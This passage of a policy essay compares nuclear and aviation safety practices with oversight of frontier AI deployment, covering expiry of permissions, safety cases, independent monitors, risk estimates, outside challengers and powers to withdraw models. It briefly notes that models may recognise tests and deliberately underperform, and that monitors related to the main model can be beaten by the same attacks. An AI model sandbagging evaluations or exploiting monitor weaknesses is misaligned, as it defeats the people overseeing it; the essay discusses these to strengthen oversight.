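At a nuclear hold point, by contrast, the operator has to persuade someone else before it can continue. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic planned an independent review of its incidents with METR. Neither company described needing anyone's consent to resume. During the pause, OpenAI also announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It may well make the framework stricter, since it had found that the existing one did not cover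 enough of the training process, but it will again be writing its own rule for when it has to stop.

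## Which of these practices would work for AI deployment?

Six practices recur in the industrial cases: fixed expiry dates, short-term permissions that depend on new evidence, independent backups, a recorded estimate of the risk, challenge from outsiders, and a credible power to stop the operation. Each works in its own industry only under certain conditions. AI developers can meet some of these conditions more easily than nuclear plant operators can, since they can test a copy of a model without shutting anything down. AI still lacks others, especially data on rare disasters and an outside body with a tested power to stop a model.

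### When should permission to run a model expire?

An expiry date makes an operator come back with evidence, but the limit has to reflect how the system changes. Regulators set limits by energy output for a reactor's graphite core and by number of flights for an aircraft fuselage. A trained model's weights, the stored numbers that make it up, do not age, but its tools and uses can change at any time.

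A date alone is a poor limit, because a model could become riskier a week after its review. Permission to postpone an evaluation or extend a safety case should end on a fixed date or when the model, its tools or its uses change materially, whichever comes first. The European Commission's Code of Practice comes close to this by calling for updates every six months and extra updates after material changes. Each Model Report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, so a report older than that no longer covers its current plans.

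The speed of the whole field is another reason to set a date. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. After t months, it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/4):

| Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| Three weeks (the Code's longest reporting delay) | 1.13 times |
| Eight weeks | 1.38 times |
| Six months | 2.8 times |
| Six months plus eight weeks | 3.9 times |

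These figures compare the best model on one date with a newer model on a later date, so they do not measure the risk that a delay adds. A model left unchanged for eight weeks does not become 38% more capable, and a model that can do tasks 38% longer is not necessarily 38% more dangerous. Newer models can even reduce the harm that an older one adds, if attackers switch to them or defenders use them to fix weaknesses.

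The pace matters more if the developer keeps improving the model, because the old evaluation then describes a weaker system. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. A reviewer would learn more from comparing that forecast with the length of a requested delay than from the doubling time.

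### Short permissions and new evidence

ONR could let Hunterston B run for a few months at a time because each inspection measured the cracks that mattered. AI developers can gather evidence more easily, since they can run the same test thousands of times. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a permission much shorter than a month would leave too little time to produce new results.

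It is harder to ensure that test results predict what happens in use. Unlike a steel sample, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Code lists this ability as a possible source of risk and requires testing methods that minimise the danger of a model deliberately underperforming. If those methods fail, repeating the test every few months will give the same false reassurance. A renewal should therefore also depend on how the model has behaved in real use.

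Research on AI safety cases is moving toward updating them as systems and evidence change. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers could already write rudimentary cases, and called for research on when and how to update them after deployment. Later proposals link each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that engineers can see which claims a change affects. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), software tracks a confidence score for each claim while the system runs, and new data can strengthen, weaken or reopen the claim. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a broader practice of "continuous recertification", in which monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation.

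The confidence-score framework relies on precise mathematical specifications. Engineers can write these for a machine with a narrow task, but not for everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a simpler method for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Staff list everything an agent depends on, then repeat a set of checks on a schedule and whenever its model, permissions or tools change. The checks look for operational failures, such as a lost connection to a data source, so passing them would not show that an agent is safe. But a developer could use the same triggers to decide when to review a safety case.

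Two problems remain. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI tools may select or produce some of the evidence, and that the system may change faster than people can revise the argument by hand. There is also no settled way to decide how much a new observation should change a claim, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for principled rules for doing so. Without them, a developer could count a month without incidents as support for its safety case but dismiss incidents when they occur.

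### How similar is similar enough?

A developer can avoid some of this work by showing that its model resembles one that it has already assessed. Under the Code, a "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt from six-monthly updates and outside evaluations. For each risk, the model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm than for the reference model.
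- It scores no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It has no known differences, including in its tools and safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model has normally been through a full risk assessment. But a model that was already on the market when the Commission published the Code also qualifies, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This avoids reassessing many older, weaker models, but it also lets a company compare a model with one that nobody has assessed under the Code.

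If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. During that time, the newer model could stay on the market even though the comparison that justified its exemption no longer holds. The company would still have to act on evidence that the newer model was itself dangerous.

The NRC relied on similarity in a more limited way in 2026, when it reviewed Project Ike, Orano's proposed uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. According to the NRC's *Acceptance of Orano Enrichment USA LLC Special Nuclear Material License Application* (2026), staff set a fast schedule partly because Orano had promised a detailed comparison with Eagle Rock, a plant that the NRC licensed in 2011 but that was never built. Staff had already noticed differences between the two plants, including in the approach to structural design, and they kept a full review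 of the new one.

World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026) reports that Orano did not provide the comparison and that NRC staff found "limited similarities" that could speed up their work. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that structural design had become a "high-impact technical issue". Orano had answered only about half of the NRC's questions before it asked for more time in October. The NRC moved the expected end of its review from 30 April to 20 June 2027.

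The late answers contributed to the seven-week delay, so it is unclear how much of it came from the weak comparison. But the mistake only caused a delay, because the NRC had used similarity to plan its review rather than to skip it, and the plant does not exist yet. The EU exception lets a company use similarity in place of an update for a model that people are already using. The company must justify the comparison in its Model Report, but the Code does not require the AI Office to agree before the exception applies.

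*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), by contrast, does not let evidence from one deployment count towards another. This would prevent false claims of similarity, but developers would have to repeat a lot of work after harmless changes. A reasonable compromise is to require a feature-by-feature comparison of the two deployments first, and a full evaluation if the developer cannot supply that comparison.

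### Backups that share the model's flaws

A backup pump is most useful if it does not fail for the same reason as the main pump. Common backups for AI include filters that block dangerous requests and software that monitors the model's answers. This software is often another AI model, and if it is a copy of the main model or closely related to it, the same trick may work on both. Copies of the main model also share its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds a trick that works on one copy can use it on all of them.

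*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns AI that controls physical machines, warns against combining evidence without considering such common causes. Five tests that all rely on the same model's judgement do not provide five independent reasons to believe a system is safe. A monitor built from a different model would be more independent, though it may have learned similar weaknesses from similar training material. Simple restrictions, such as blocking the model's internet access, do not depend on another model's judgement.

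AI developers have one advantage over reactor operators, because they can measure how often two safeguards fail together. A developer can collect thousands of attacks that get past the model's own refusals and count how many also get past the monitor. If 200 out of every 1,000 do, either the two safeguards share some weaknesses or the monitor is poor. The result applies only to attacks the developer knows about, and real attackers will keep looking for ones that get past both.

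### Can anyone estimate the added risk?

Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a delay from records of many similar pumps and valves, then compare it with an agreed limit. AI developers have plenty of data on common failures, because a popular model handles so many conversations, but almost none on disasters. If a model runs for six months without causing a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about six a year. Ten similar models with clean records over the same period would lower that upper bound to about 0.6 a year, but the developers might have replaced them all by then.

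Another option is to estimate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines seven parts of an argument that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%.

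This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them is wrong. Several different arguments for the same conclusion could give more confidence. But *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether a model is 94% or 95% likely to be safe.

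The Code lets companies describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", which nobody can multiply by the length of a delay, as engineers do with core damage frequency. A written judgement is still useful if it explains what the missing evaluation might reveal, how many people could be harmed in the meantime and how quickly the developer could respond. Reviewers can then challenge the reasoning before the delay starts and later check it against what happened. GAO could not do this check properly for Davis-Besse because the NRC had recorded so little.

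### Who challenges the safety case?

A company that writes a safety case has a reason to look for evidence that its system is safe and overlook the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the objections of Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer who it says is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. It also quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The review found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". It also described a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

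Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern about safety cases, but they reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development. Their defence against that claim is weaker for AI, because Feakins and colleagues found that developers mostly do write AI safety cases at the end. In these cases, developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of design decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step.

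The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should bring together evidence about risk throughout development. This is good practice, but a company under pressure to launch may not follow it. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft was poor even though Britain had used safety cases in its nuclear industry since 1965.

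Another reply is to make the search for objections part of the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a documented search for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and describes a full counter-case for the opposite conclusion. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording which claims an objection affects and whether it came from an expert, an incident or a software tool. But *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that the search can suffer from the same bias if reviewers don't follow a systematic process. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

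Even that may not remove the problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. On a mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf do not suffer badly from it. One possible reason is that they work to detailed technical standards. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent.

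Outsiders need access to the system as well as permission to object. The Code requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe. Companies normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators get better technical access than the campaigners had at Diablo Canyon, but the Code gives them no say in whether a company gets more time. A company can also launch without an outside evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

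### Who can switch a model off?

A hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, is more like Japan's reactors than Edenville Dam, because stopping it removes most of the danger. The developer can quickly withdraw the model, disable one of its tools or limit access to users it has vetted. The main difficulty is that this would disrupt customers who depend on the model, so a reviewer should ask in advance which functions the developer could turn off separately.

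Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them all, so permission to run the model cannot really expire. The developer also cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. It is therefore more practical to finish the evaluation before release. Theft of the weights creates the same problems for a hosted model, so whether a delay is acceptable also depends on how well the developer protects the weights.

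The power to stop is most credible when someone other than the developer can use it. OpenAI itself decided to pause its largest planned training run (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Signatories of the Code promise to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable or likely to soon become so, but they judge this themselves. The Commission can step in, but its enforcement powers are still new. In the United States, OpenAI says it supports mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

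### A request for eight more weeks

Suppose a developer delivered a Model Report on 1 March for one of its most capable models, which it hosts itself. The next update is due by 1 September, but the developer asks to deliver it eight weeks late, on 27 October. It proposes to rely until then on software that flags dangerous answers from the model. The Code allows a delay of only three weeks, so a reviewer would need wider powers to approve the other five weeks.

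The reviewer should first ask what has changed since March. If nothing has, the Code's exception for unchanged models applies and the developer does not need more time. The request therefore suggests that something has changed, or that the developer cannot rule it out. If the change is a new tool, the developer could disable it until the evaluation is complete. That would be safer than monitoring because it would remove the new danger.

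| Question | Answer that favours approval | Answer that favours refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed? | A few known changes that the developer can reverse | Major new abilities or uses |
| Which work is late? | One outside study; tests for the gravest risks are complete | Most of the evaluation |
| Why does it need eight weeks? | The study has a fixed end date, and the developer raised the problem early | Staff were busy with another launch |
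| What can the monitor see? | All uses of the model, including its actions through tools | Only the text of individual answers |
| Does it share the model's weaknesses? | Recent outside attacks rarely beat both | The monitor is a copy of the model, or nobody has checked |
| What happens after an alert? | The system blocks the action, and staff are always on duty | Staff review a sample later |

A good test result for the monitor would not settle the matter. Even if it caught all 300 dangerous requests made by outside testers, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. Suppose the model handles 10 million conversations a day and one in a million is a serious attempt to cause harm. About six of the 560 attempts over eight weeks could then get through, and many more could if attackers share a trick that works. Six successes might be tolerable if the attempts were fraud, but not if they were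 requests for help with a biological weapon.

Some of those attempts would also get through if the update arrived on time, so the delay adds only the harm that the developer would have prevented by finishing the evaluation sooner. If the late study concerns biological weapons, the reviewer should ask what the developer would do if the results were bad, and whether it could do that now.

Monitoring also cannot replace an evaluation, because it detects some dangerous uses as they happen, while an evaluation is meant to find abilities that nobody has used yet. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly concludes that monitoring AI agents is a necessary layer of validation but does not replace other evidence. However good the monitor is, a reviewer should therefore refuse the request if the developer has not yet tested for the most serious risks.

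If the answers are good, the reviewer could approve the delay on these conditions:

- The developer adds no new abilities, tools or groups of users until it delivers the update.
- By 1 September, it delivers all finished results, a written estimate of the added risk and an outside challenger's strongest objections.
- The first permission lasts four weeks. The developer gets the other four only if the new results and the monitoring records support the case for waiting.
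- The developer restricts or withdraws the model if the monitor stops working, attackers repeatedly get past it or a serious incident undermines the case for waiting.
- The developer publishes the new date and the reason for the delay, leaving out details that would help attackers.
- On 27 October, the developer turns off the functions that the missing work covers, unless it has delivered the update and the results support keeping them on. If it cannot separate those functions, it withdraws the model.
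- The following update stays due on 1 March instead of moving to 27 April.
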